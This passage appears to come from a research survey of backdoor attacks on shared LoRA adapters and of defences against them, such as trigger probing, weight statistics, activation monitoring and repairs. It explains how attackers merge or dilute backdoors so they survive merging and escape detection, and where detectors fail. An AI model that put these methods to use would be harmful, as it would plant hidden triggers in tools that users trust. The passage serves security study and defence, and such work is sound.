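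A more elaborate version of LoRATK, which combines the task adapter with parts of two backdoor adapters, did better on Mistral's coding test, scoring 26.3 percent with a success rate of 99.4 percent. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct it scored 71.5 percent on medical questions and 53.1 percent on coding, with success rates of about 97 percent. The nearest rival, Dong and colleagues' FUSION attack, merges in a backdoor adapter that covers every kind of matrix. It did equally well on the medical questions but scored 38.1 percent on coding. On Mistral's coding test, however, FUSION kept a higher score than either version of LoRATK, so no single way of merging was best on every test.

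The wording of the poisoned examples also affected whether a backdoor survived. When every poisoned example had the same answer, the negative-answer backdoor worked 0.6 percent of the time after a simple merge of adapters that changed the same matrices, and the refusal backdoor worked 7.2 percent of the time. With varied answers, those rates rose to 27.6 and 41.5 percent. Dong and colleagues, however, had found that varied wording made the backdoor harder to learn when they trained ChatGLM2 directly. The two results are compatible if repetition helps an adapter memorise a response but makes that response easier to disrupt in a merge.

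Li and colleagues repeated the feed-forward merge for their survey and found that task accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less. Their result on the backdoor itself is harder to interpret, because one of their base models refused at most 2 percent of harmful requests even before the merge. Its compliance afterwards is therefore almost no evidence of whether the backdoor worked.

LoRATK takes little work because the attacker treats all task adapters alike, but it affects some adapters more than others. An attacker who merged the same backdoor into a thousand adapters without testing them would release some that worked normally and others that had become noticeably worse. Testing every adapter would catch the bad ones but bring back some of the task-by-task work that the merge was meant to remove.

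### Rebuilding the missing data

Chen and colleagues work on one adapter at a time and try to replace the training data they lack. They describe their Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack (CBA) as "black-box", which is misleading because the attacker has the adapter's weights and can observe its internal activity. The label fits only the training data, so "gray-box" would describe the attacker's overall access better.

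CBA must preserve the adapter's performance on its task, make the trigger work, and change behaviour very little on everything else. Heavy poisoning helps with the trigger but harms the other two aims. Chen and colleagues therefore poison an adapter heavily, then dilute it with the clean one.

The attackers need examples of the task to create poisoned data. They use a strong language model to generate plausible prompts from the adapter's documentation, then run the clean adapter on those prompts to get answers. The answers show how the adapter actually behaves, but only on prompts generated by another model.

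To get varied prompts, Chen and colleagues monitor the channels between A and B in each corrected matrix. They count a channel as covered once some prompt makes it one of the most active in its layer. They keep prompts that cover new channels, generate variations on them, and stop when further prompts add no coverage. The method borrows from fuzzing, a software testing technique in which a program generates many inputs and favours those that reach untested parts of the code.

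For four adapters, the method produced 330 to 1,520 examples and covered 42 to 74 percent of the channels. As a check, Chen and colleagues trained clean adapters on the synthetic examples alone. The adapters for judging safety, masking personal data and answering medical questions slightly outscored the originals. The chatbot adapter did worse, scoring 0.761 for text quality against the original's 0.830. A narrow task is probably easier to reconstruct from its description than general conversation, which has no obvious boundary.

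#### Trading success for fewer false triggers

The dilution step depends on which parts of the clean adapter matter most for its task. Chen and colleagues rescale one channel at a time and measure how far the model's outputs move. They then blend the two adapters channel by channel:

blended channel i = wᵢ × clean channel i + (1 − wᵢ) × poisoned channel i

The clean weight wᵢ is larger for channels that matter more to the task, so the poisoned adapter contributes mainly to the less important channels, where it should do less harm. Raising the clean weights lowers the false trigger rate and usually the success rate too. The attacker can adjust this balance without retraining.

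Chen and colleagues tested six public adapters made by other people. The first four scores in the table are accuracy, text quality, the share of personal details masked and a rating by another language model. The fifth, for the Russian adapter, is perplexity, for which lower is better, and the sixth is the share of database queries that were valid. The final column gives the worst result among three other attacks: training a heavily poisoned adapter from scratch, training the existing adapter further, and FUSION.

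| Adapter | Task score before | Task score after | Attack success rate (%) | False trigger rate (%) | Highest false trigger rate among other attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 0.931 | 0.954 | 82.4 | 6.8 | 24.3 |
| Chatbot | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78.2 | 34.5 | 78.2 |
| Personal-data masking | 0.957 | 0.963 | 76.6 | 18.2 | 60.9 |
| Medical questions | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67.1 | 33.8 | 60.1 |
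| Russian satirical news | 2.33 | 2.17 | 94.0 | 13.8 | not compared |
| Database queries | 0.936 | 0.931 | 94.5 | 25.8 | not compared |

Scores barely changed across quite different tasks, and three improved. That is a good result for an attacker who never saw the original training data.

Chen and colleagues report that CBA cuts the false trigger rate by 50 to 70 percent compared with other methods, but this covers only the first four adapters and compares CBA with the worst rival for each. The exact reductions range from 44 to 72 percent. For the other two adapters, they compared CBA only with their own poisoned adapter before dilution, and the rate fell by about 80 percent for one and 60 percent for the other.

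A fairer test of the channel-by-channel weighting is to compare it with a plain blend that gives every channel the same weight. Chen and colleagues tested such a blend, and its success rate was higher than CBA's on all four adapters, by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Its false trigger rates were 9.5, 41.6, 31.9 and 39.9 percent, in the order of the table. Compared with this blend, weighting each channel separately cut false triggers by 15 to 43 percent. Much of the larger reduction apparently came simply from mixing in the clean adapter.

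Chen and colleagues also reversed the weighting, so that the poisoned adapter dominated the most important channels. Success rose to between 86 and 96 percent on the first four adapters, but the false trigger rate also rose, to 23 percent for the safety classifier and to between 60 and 75 percent for the other three.

Even the diluted adapters mostly fail a strict reading of the third condition. Only the safety classifier comes close to meeting it. Its false trigger rate rose by about 2 percentage points. The figures are consistent with a test of 148 messages, in which false triggers would have risen from 7 to 10. The altered chatbot and medical adapter misfired on about a third of the test inputs, up from none.

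Those test inputs were harder than ordinary use, because some contained part of the trigger sentence or replaced the trigger topic with another, so a third of them misfiring doesn't mean that a third of everyday conversations would. Still, Dong and colleagues, who had real task data, kept unwanted output below 1 percent on clean questions. The definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the lack of task data may well make the repackager's backdoor less precise.

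#### Backdoors in attention-only adapters

CBA keeps the layout of the original adapter. The safety, masking and medical adapters correct only query and value matrices, so their backdoors sit entirely in the attention layers. This answers a question that Lelle left open, as does a control experiment in *LoRATK*, in which adapters with only query and value corrections learned their backdoors from scratch with 100 percent success. Rejecting adapters that change other layers therefore gives a user little protection.

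The difference in layout may also explain why FUSION succeeded only 21 to 64 percent of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests but about 90 percent or more on Llama in Liu and colleagues' LoRATK tests. The merged backdoor could use the feed-forward layers in all of the LoRATK tests but in only one of Chen and colleagues' four. That test used the chatbot, the only adapter of the four with feed-forward corrections, and had the highest success rate.

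### When the victim does the merging

Users also merge fine-tuned models themselves, to get several skills in one. An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive this has a different problem from a repackager, because the attacker trains the uploaded model but doesn't control the final weights. In the simplest methods, the merged weights are

W' = W + k(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ... + Δₙ)

where each Δ is one model's change to the base weights. If the user averages six models, k is 1/6, and the backdoor enters the merged model at a sixth of its original strength.

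*BadMerging* (2024) introduced an attack on merged models in which the attacker supplies only one of the models being merged, but the attack depended on full fine-tuning. When Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated it on an image classifier in *LoBAM*, its success rate fell from 98.6 percent with full fine-tuning to 57.3 percent with LoRA at rank 8. The LoRA model had also moved only about 1/24 as far from the base weights as the fully fine-tuned model. Luong and Chen had blamed LoRA's weak corrections for its failure to erase backdoors, and the same weakness hinders the attacker here.

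LoBAM compensates for the small changes LoRA makes by strengthening the backdoor before release. The attacker trains one clean and one poisoned model and amplifies the difference between them. In merges of six models, the attack succeeded 96 to nearly 100 percent of the time with three merging methods, and 74 to 86 percent with a fourth that learns how much weight to give each contribution. When the other five contributors also used LoRA, the attack succeeded more than 98 percent of the time with all four methods, perhaps because their changes were also small.

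The attacker in LoBAM needs the base model and a dataset for one task. Yin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the other models, their training data or the merging method, with one exception. To attack a task that another contributor's model performs, the attacker needs a few images of the class that the merged model should wrongly choose, and so must guess that somebody will include that task.

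LoBAM's main results are success rates, which don't show whether the uploaded model still works. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested LoBAM on Llama-3-8B in *Merge Hijacking*. With moderate amplification, the backdoor almost vanished after merging. With stronger amplification, it succeeded every time, but the uploaded model scored zero on its advertised task. A user who tried the model before merging it would have thrown it away. A better adaptation might do less damage, since LoBAM was designed for image models and Yuan and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method.

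Their own attack starts from public datasets for several unrelated tasks. They isolate the weight change that the backdoor causes across all these tasks, strengthen it, and then train the model on the task they plan to advertise. This attacker must know the exact base model but doesn't know how many models the victim will merge, what those models do or how the victim will combine them.

In merges of three Llama models, the backdoor worked 92 to 100 percent of the time with four merging methods. A backdoor planted by ordinary poisoning worked every time before the merge but never afterwards. Accuracy on the advertised task was 1 to 3 percentage points below that of a clean merge, and accuracy on the other two tasks hardly changed. The attack succeeded every time in merges of up to six models, but it weakened when the victim gave the malicious model a very small share of the merge.

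The public datasets partly make up for what the attacker doesn't know about the victim's other tasks. With only one dataset, the attack succeeded 87 percent of the time, but accuracy on the advertised task fell from 77.8 to 60.4 percent. With four, the attack always succeeded and accuracy was 74.2 percent. Yuan and colleagues trained with LoRA but describe the upload as a model, not a separate adapter file, so their results are less direct evidence about adapter hubs.

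People who use image generators often load several adapters at once without merging them. Lyu and colleagues loaded four together, one of them backdoored. A backdoor in an object adapter worked 91.6 percent of the time, down from 99.8 percent when that adapter was loaded alone, and a backdoor in an artistic-style adapter fell from 81.4 to 65.5 percent. Scores for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts also fell, from 31.2 to 27.3 for the object adapter and from 30.6 to 23.4 for the style adapter. Some of that decline could come from loading any four adapters together, even if none had a backdoor.

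Combining adapters can also replace the trigger. *LoRango* (2026), on image generators, and *Colluding LoRA* (2026), on language models, describe adapters that appear harmless alone and misbehave only when a user combines them with particular others. Instead of getting special text into a prompt, the attacker must get one victim to choose two or more matching adapters.

### What replaces the missing knowledge

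| Attack | What the attacker no longer needs | What the attacker must assume instead |
|---|---|---|
| LoRATK | Task data, or any training for each new adapter | The task can tolerate the added corrections, although coding often could not |
| CBA | The original training data | Generated prompts resemble real use, and the attacker can study each adapter internally |
| LoBAM | The other models, their data and the merging method | The uploaded model can survive amplification well enough for someone to choose it |
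| Merge Hijacking | The same, including the number of models and their tasks | Public tasks stand in for the victim's, and the victim gives the malicious model a large enough share |

LoRATK suits an attacker who wants wide reach and can accept some damaged adapters, while CBA suits one who has picked a particular adapter and can spend time on it. Both attackers still need the trigger to appear when the model is used. Liu and colleagues set this problem aside because almost any reasonable phrase can serve as a trigger. That gives the attacker plenty of choice, but it doesn't show that a victim will type the chosen phrase.

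The attacker also has to persuade people to download the altered copy. Usefulness may be enough to attract users to an adapter that has no competitors, but the original usually remains on the hub and performs about as well as the copy or better. The attacker may need a more convincing description, a new combination of skills or a place to publish the copy where the original isn't available. None of these experiments measured whether users would choose the copy.

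## Detection experiments and the limits of clean performance as a disguise

An attacker keeps performance on clean inputs high so that nobody suspects the adapter. Whether this works depends on what the defender can examine, so the defender needs a threat model too.

Lelle gives the defender the adapter's weights, the base model's weights and the adapter's stated task. The defender can run the model on any input, and may also have a trusted clean adapter for the same task, but does not have the training data, the trigger, the output the attacker wants or any reliable information about who made the adapter. The goal is to give each adapter a risk score that is higher for poisoned adapters than for clean ones.

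Moderators on sharing sites are in a similar position. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderator who has an image adapter and its base model but can't trust the uploader's description, tags or sample pictures. Moderators of a site with thousands of uploads may only have time to inspect the weights, whereas a user who deploys one adapter can observe how it behaves in use.

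### Why a task benchmark misses the backdoor

A task benchmark is a set of ordinary inputs with known answers. The attacker trains the adapter to answer such inputs correctly, so the benchmark measures the performance the attacker has tried to preserve.

A larger benchmark hardly helps. If the trigger appears by chance in one out of a million ordinary inputs, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1 percent chance of including it. Even then, one wrong answer would lower accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

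Backdoors sometimes lower accuracy slightly, but accuracy also varies among clean adapters. Lelle trained three clean adapters on the same data, changing only the random choices made during training, and they scored 94.0, 95.7 and 96.6 percent. Adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples averaged between 94.5 and 96.8 percent, with no downward trend as the backdoor grew stronger. A user with a single adapter couldn't tell whether a one-point drop in accuracy came from poisoning or chance.

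Inputs outside the benchmark can be more revealing. The adapters that Chen and colleagues altered kept their task scores but misfired on up to a third of the test inputs, some of which resembled the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to guess which inputs to try.

### Probing with likely triggers

Lelle built a detector around such guesses. It puts 21 phrases, one at a time, in front of malicious messages that the adapter ought to flag. For each phrase p, r(p) is the share of messages that the adapter passes as benign. The detector then calculates two scores:

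mean = average of r(p) over all phrases

gap = highest r(p) − mean

A backdoor that responds to one phrase produces a large gap, while one that responds to many phrases raises the mean.

Lelle tested these scores on 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for the 1.5B Qwen model and reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, AUC is the share of the 120 possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter in which the poisoned adapter scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

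The detector ranked all 120 pairs correctly when the list included the trigger, and also when Lelle removed the trigger but left in other citations from the same series, because these adapters responded to the series abbreviation. Without any citations from that series, AUC fell to 0.908 for the gap and 0.925 for the mean, equivalent to ranking about 109 and 111 pairs correctly. With the cut-off set to flag no clean adapters, the gap identified 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the mean identified 26. All the missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor.

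An AUC of 0.92 still overstates how well a defender with no idea of the trigger would do, because the reduced list included other technical citations, which weakly activated the backdoor. Lelle's longer trigger, written mostly in everyday words, was a harder test because the adapters responded to almost nothing else. When the list had no phrase resembling it, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.029 and the three poisoned ones had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031. The gap therefore failed to distinguish the poisoned adapters from the clean one, although the backdoors usually worked. The mean detected two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was right at the cut-off.

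Four clean adapters are also too few to set a cut-off. If the cut-off is the highest of four clean scores, a fifth clean adapter has about a one in five chance of exceeding it. The clean adapter in the longer-trigger experiment exceeded the original cut-off of 0.025, with a gap of 0.031 on the full list, although that list had 45 phrases, which gives more chances for a high score. The original cut-off correctly sorted the 7B Qwen and Llama adapters Lelle tried, but each of those tests included only one clean adapter.

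The method also relies on knowing what misbehaviour would look like. A defender can easily guess that a backdoored security filter will pass malicious messages. A chatbot has no such obvious r(p), because it might promote a product, insult a politician or do something nobody has thought of.

Searching for a trigger automatically could reduce the guesswork. Lelle tried a version of Neural Cleanse, an older method that looks for a small addition to the input that changes the model's answer. On three clean and three poisoned adapters, it ranked all nine clean-poisoned pairs correctly. Another older method, STRIP, mixes unrelated material into an input and treats an unusually steady answer as a sign of a trigger. It ranked every pair the wrong way round, for an AUC of 0, because the clean adapters still classified the messages as malicious whatever Lelle added, while the poisoned adapters' answers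 varied. Six adapters make a very small test, but the reversal is a good reason to recheck a detector's assumptions on each new task.

### Inspecting the weights

A defender can inspect an adapter's weights without guessing trigger phrases or running the model. PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, trains a classifier on the weights of adapters already labelled benign or backdoored, and the classifier judges each new adapter as a whole. As Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRAScan*, a user whose adapter is flagged must either discard it or find another way to make it safe, so a false alarm leads to the loss of a good adapter or to unnecessary work.

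Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce an adapter to 20 numbers. They take the corrections to the four attention matrices in one layer and calculate five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and measures overall size
- the largest singular value's share of the total
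- how evenly the singular values are spread
- how many of the entries are extreme

They expected that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response would concentrate the correction in a few directions. For each model family, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifier combines the 20 numbers into one score.

The classifiers then made no mistakes on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters for each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The benign test adapters covered general instructions, school mathematics and reading comprehension. The true false-alarm rate for each model could still be nearly 6 percent, because only 50 benign adapters were tested.

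The larger uncertainty is whether the result extends to other attacks. The poisoned adapters had the same two types of trigger in training and testing, so the classifiers were tested only on new examples of familiar attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also list the tasks of the benign adapters but only the trigger types and poisoning rates of the poisoned ones, so it is hard to rule out that the classifiers partly learned a difference in training data. Their main experiments apparently applied LoRA to a single layer, and a backdoor confined to four matrices may be easier to detect than one spread across a whole model.

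In a side experiment, the attacker's chosen output could sometimes be read from the weights by translating the strongest direction of one correction into words and looking for the output among the top 20. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, the output was usually absent, but with 5 percent it ranked about fifth on average.

Lelle found a simpler statistic that needs only clean adapters for comparison. It is the standard deviation of the sizes of an adapter's 196 corrections, after adjusting each size for the dimensions of the matrix. On the same 34 adapters for the 1.5B model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, including those that phrase probing had missed. But the lowest poisoned score was only about 1 percent above the highest clean score, and the separation did not hold on other models.

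| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC for variation in size | AUC for average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

Lelle attributes the failure at 7B to the random values from which training starts. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of the standard deviation on the 7B model. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. Five of the poisoned 7B adapters had backdoors that seldom worked, which made the test harder. But adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that nearly always worked, and their scores still overlapped with those of clean adapters.

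The average size of the corrections separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but this is weak evidence. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in 20 by chance, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

A cut-off also has to match the adapter's rank. The cut-off set for rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. The rank is in the configuration file, so a defender can train clean adapters at the same rank and set a new cut-off. Differences in training data are harder to deal with. All of Lelle's adapters learned one task from the same messages, and a 1 percent margin might easily disappear among adapters that strangers trained on different tasks.

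Lelle reached different conclusions from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues about which measurements best reveal a poisoned adapter. In Lelle's tests on the 1.5B model, the best clue was how much the corrections varied in size, and their average size did nearly as well. Several measures of how concentrated a correction was in a few directions did little better than guessing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was the weakest of their five clues, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone, while the largest singular value's share scored 0.75 to 0.83. The layers, tasks and triggers all differed, so both findings may be right, but there is no known signature that all poisoned adapters share.

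### Monitoring the adapter at work

A user who can't tell whether an adapter has a backdoor could still load it and try to block the trigger. The LoRAScan system of Obidov and colleagues does this by monitoring the compressed signal that leaves the matrix A. It measures the size of this signal for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. If M is the largest value and a is the average, the score for one corrected matrix is

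s = M × log(1 + M/a)

The score is high when the signal is strong and concentrated on a few tokens. Before deployment, LoRAScan processes 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5 percent of corrected matrices whose scores vary least. It then rejects any prompt whose average score across those matrices, after normalisation, is far above the usual range.

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters from a public benchmark, using five models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The backdoors made the models drop their safety refusals, refuse harmless requests or add negative phrases. LoRAScan rejected 98.5 percent of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.6 percent of 12,475 clean ones.

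Three existing detectors did worse. ONION, which looks for words that make a text less fluent, rejected 72.1 percent of triggered prompts. ConfGuard, which looks for unusually confident output, caught every backdoor that caused refusals but at most 39 percent of the others on any model. BEAT measures how a prompt affects the model's refusal of a harmful request. It caught jailbreak triggers well on Llama-2 but was almost useless against backdoors that caused refusals. LoRAScan's rejection rate depended heavily on which matrices it monitored, and fell to 81.2 percent when it monitored all of them.

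LoRAScan doesn't alter the model's answers, so it reduces clean utility only by rejecting 3.4 percent of clean prompts. At 10,000 clean requests a day, that is about 340 rejected requests. If triggers are rare, nearly all rejected prompts will be innocent. Obidov and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the 99.9th percentile of a bell curve, which should reject about 0.1 percent of clean prompts. The actual rate was more than 30 times higher. Their 40 calibration prompts were general instructions, so a user who sends mostly code or medical notes might see more rejections.

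The triggers in the benchmark were words, phrases or combinations of them, so the test doesn't cover topic triggers like those of Chen and colleagues. Monitoring also requires access to the model's internal activations. A customer who uses the adapter through another company's service doesn't have this access, though the company could run the monitor itself.

### Repairing a suspect adapter

A defender can try to remove the backdoor instead of blocking prompts. Obidov and colleagues compared seven methods that change the model or how it generates text. With no defence, 97.4 percent of triggered prompts produced the attacker's behaviour. Further training on clean data reduced that rate to 9.1 percent, but the other six methods left it at about 91 percent on average.

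Further training could do harm too. On Llama-3, it cut the success rate of the jailbreak backdoors from 86 to 52 percent but raised compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger from 3 to 52 percent. The trigger no longer made a difference because the model complied with about half of harmful requests either way. A defender who measured only attack success would have counted this as an improvement.

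*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's activations while it generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. The method first records activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages, called the refusal direction, shows how the model separates requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. In tests on Llama-3.1, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. LoRA-Patch pushes activations in the last eight layers mainly along the base model's refusal direction.

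The patch was tested against five kinds of backdoor, all designed to stop the model from refusing requests. The table gives average percentages before and after the patch was applied.

| Model and task | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 76.8 → 39.0 | 72.3 → 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.7 → 40.2 | 70.6 → 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 78.2 → 50.1 | 59.7 → 57.4 |
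| Llama-3-8B, commonsense | 73.5 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense | 75.4 → 60.4 | 79.7 → 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, commonsense | 78.6 → 71.1 | 80.2 → 79.9 |

On the mathematics adapters, clean fine-tuning, pruning and a method called CROW left attack success between 72 and 80 percent. Clean fine-tuning had only the same small amount of clean data as LoRA-Patch, which may be why it did so much worse than in the comparison by Obidov and colleagues. LoRA-Patch was clearly better, but the backdoors still worked in 39 to 71 percent of cases.

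When Huo and colleagues intervened more strongly by steering the middle layers of Llama-3, attack success fell to zero, but so did accuracy on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics is also an incomplete measure of clean utility for this defence, because a model pushed towards refusal could start refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. These results may not carry over to a backdoor that recommends a product, since it may barely affect the refusal direction.

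### When a repaired backdoor comes back

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied repairs that edit the adapter's weights. Their basic method adds short endings to a dozen ordinary instructions and records how each of the adapter's corrections responds. It then finds the main direction u of those responses and removes it from the matrix B:

B' = (I − uuᵀ)B

This cut the attack success rate from 60.4 percent to zero. The defender didn't need to know the trigger, because harmless polite endings gave nearly the same direction as the trigger. Fu and Gao explain that B stretches its input most strongly along its own main direction, which is why many different endings can reveal that direction. The method may therefore remove the adapter's strongest direction even when that direction serves the stated task.

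Fu and Gao then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked 92 to 100 percent of the time with most of the repair methods they compared, including standard projection, pruning and LoRA-Patch. With a version that projected both A and B, the backdoor worked 48.7 percent of the time. After a second pass, it worked every time with all of these methods.

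One pass over the same five examples left the clean base model with an attack success rate of zero, so the quick recovery of the repaired adapters suggests that part of the backdoor had survived the repair. The second pass isn't evidence of this, because after two passes the clean base model also had a backdoor that worked every time. Fu and Gao attribute the quick recovery to A, which standard projection leaves unchanged. A still responds to the trigger, so a training step can restore the missing direction in B.

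The practical risk depends on who does the retraining. An adapter's publisher has no access to the user's repaired copy, so someone would have to get poisoned examples into the user's later training data. An attacker who can do that may not need what remains of the old backdoor, since five examples were enough to create a new one. Those examples would probably be mixed with clean data, which could slow down reviving the old backdoor or creating a new one.

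Fu and Gao also propose a stronger repair that removes six of the adapter's eight directions and replaces them with directions from a benign adapter. The backdoor worked about 1 percent of the time after the first pass and 43 percent after the second, on 50 prompts with three random seeds. The benign directions improved the prediction of ordinary text, lowering perplexity from 23.3 to 6.5. But this repair requires a benign adapter, and it keeps so little of the original that the user might do better to train a new one.

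### Separate tests, separate goals

The poisoned Qwen adapters in Lelle did about as well as clean ones on their stated task at both 1.5B and 7B. The 1.5B adapters failed weight inspection, but many of the 7B adapters passed it even though nobody had tried to make their weights look normal. Passing task tests and passing weight inspection are therefore separate goals, as are avoiding unusual activations when the trigger appears and surviving a repair. A threat model should state which of these the attacker is pursuing.

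A repackager faces a check that a publisher doesn't. If the original adapter is still available, a defender can compare the two files and see that the weights differ. A difference doesn't prove malice, because people also alter adapters for good reasons, but it gives the defender a reason to investigate even if both copies score the same on the task.

Detection scores also depend on which attacks were tested. Lelle, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and Obidov and colleagues all tested backdoors created by training on poisoned data, so their scores may not hold for a backdoor merged into somebody else's adapter, or for one diluted with clean weights as in CBA. An attacker who prepares for a particular defence can also weaken it, as Huo and colleagues found with their own defence. If the cryptographic assumptions behind Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem hold, no query-based detector can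 catch every attacker.

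## Surveys of adapter hubs, reported incidents and official taxonomies

Laboratory attacks matter to the public only if people load adapters made by strangers. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, hosts many such adapters. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted the adapters there for four popular base models and read their configuration files to see which used LoRA.

| Base model | Shared adapters | LoRA adapters | LoRA share (%) |
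|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1,909 | 1,836 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 | 92.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 | 93.9 |

Across the four base models, 4,311 of the 4,543 adapters (95 percent) used LoRA. Experiments on LoRA therefore cover most of the adapters people share, at least for these models. Liu and colleagues chose base models with many adapters, so the proportion could be different for others, and all four models are now old.

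Their search of the site for "LoRA" also returned more than 36,000 results. This count is rougher, because a word search can include image adapters and duplicates and can miss adapters with other names. Chen and colleagues report over 3,000 LoRA adapters for the Llama series, which fits the 3,415 in the table's three Llama rows.

These upload counts don't show how many people use the files. One adapter could run on thousands of computers while hundreds of others go unused. The evidence of use is indirect. Several programs for running models let users switch adapters while the model is running, and Liu and colleagues report that one of them, vLLM, added the feature because of strong community interest. They also describe communities that use adapters to give a chatbot the personality of a fictional character. Many of these groups share files on semi-private channels such as Discord, so a count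 of Hugging Face uploads would miss those files.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the demand for such characters with a report that character.ai handles 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. But character.ai runs its own hosted service, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people load a stranger's adapter on their own computers.

Chen and colleagues describe adapter ranks of 8 and 16 as common and 64 as atypical, so the rank 8 and rank 16 adapters in Lelle have realistic ranks.

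### How many adapters have public training data

A repackager's job is much easier if they can get the adapter's original training data. Chen and colleagues examined 311 LoRA adapters to see how often this data is available. They write in their introduction that about 89 percent of adapters either have no released training data or were trained directly on public datasets. Taken literally, this figure combines adapters whose data is unreleased with adapters whose data is public, which are opposite situations for an attacker.

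The appendix to the same paper has a clearer breakdown.

| Category | Adapters | Share (%) | What a repackager can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private | 221 | 71 | No training data |
| Semi-public | 55 | 18 | A public dataset, but not the code that modified it |
| Fully public | 35 | 11 | The training data |

The 89 percent is the sum of the top two rows. For the 71 percent of adapters whose data is fully private, the attacker has to reconstruct the data, as CBA assumes. For the semi-public adapters, the attacker can start from the public dataset and only has to guess how the adapter's creator filtered or rewrote it. For the remaining 11 percent, the attacker can download the data and train a new adapter almost as the publisher did, so there is little difference between a repackager and the publisher.

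The attacker can get at least some relevant data for 90 of the 311 adapters, or 29 percent. Data is missing for most adapters, but for fewer than the headline figure suggests.

Missing training data also hinders defenders. The weight statistics in Lelle worked best when the defender had clean adapters trained on the same messages as the suspect one. Someone who downloads a fully private adapter can't train clean adapters for comparison without first reconstructing the data, just as the repackager must.

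Chen and colleagues do not explain in the appendix how they chose the 311 adapters, so the percentages may not hold for Hugging Face as a whole. The survey also gives every adapter equal weight. If the most popular adapters tend to have public data, a typical user is more likely to have an adapter with public data than the table suggests.

### What a hub can check

Chen and colleagues write that users can upload adapters without systematic review and that no authoritative body vets them. Li and colleagues also say that adapter sharing lacks institutional review. Neither claim comes from an audit of how a particular hub handles uploads. Chen and colleagues cite four papers in support, on the model supply chain, the regulation of frontier AI, poisoned instruction data and backdoors in general, but these are weak evidence about upload checks.

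A hub would find this screening difficult even if it tried. A commercial fine-tuning service receives the training data, runs the training and can test the model before handing it over. Li and colleagues report that checks at these stages can catch openly harmful data. A hub that receives an adapter has only the finished weights and any description the uploader provided.

Scanning the weights for backdoors would run into the problem of false alarms. Suppose a hub has 36,000 adapters and 36 of them have backdoors. A detector that catches 90 percent of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones would flag about 32 bad adapters and 360 good ones. Only about one flagged adapter in twelve would have a backdoor, and the moderators would still have to work out which, without knowing any of the triggers. (The 36 and the error rates are invented.)

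Digital signatures would help against some attackers. Red Hat, a company that sells software for running AI systems, recommends that organisations keep approved adapters in a private store, identify each one by its hash, and sign a record of who trained it and on what data. A hash would reveal that someone had swapped the file after approval, and a signature would make it harder for a repackager to pass off an altered copy as the original. Neither would stop a publisher who signs an adapter that had a backdoor from the start, though the signature would give investigators a name if anyone found the backdoor.

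### Demonstrations by researchers and companies

Lelle, Liu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all built the backdoors they tested. Chen and colleagues came closest to a real case because they altered other people's public adapters, but they didn't release the altered versions. These experiments show what an attacker could do but can't measure how often it happens.

The same is true of *JailbreakLoRA*, a 2026 paper that demonstrates another attack aimed at sharing platforms. It argues that earlier researchers focused on high success rates and neglected the fact that people download adapters to make a model better at some task. This criticism is fair for some earlier attacks, but Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had already made the adapter's usefulness part of the attacker's plan.

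Companies have also publicised the danger. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, argues that many Western organisations run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers to avoid sending data to a foreign service. This addresses the network risk, but the model may be part of an agent (a system that can use tools such as email) and can do harm from inside the organisation.

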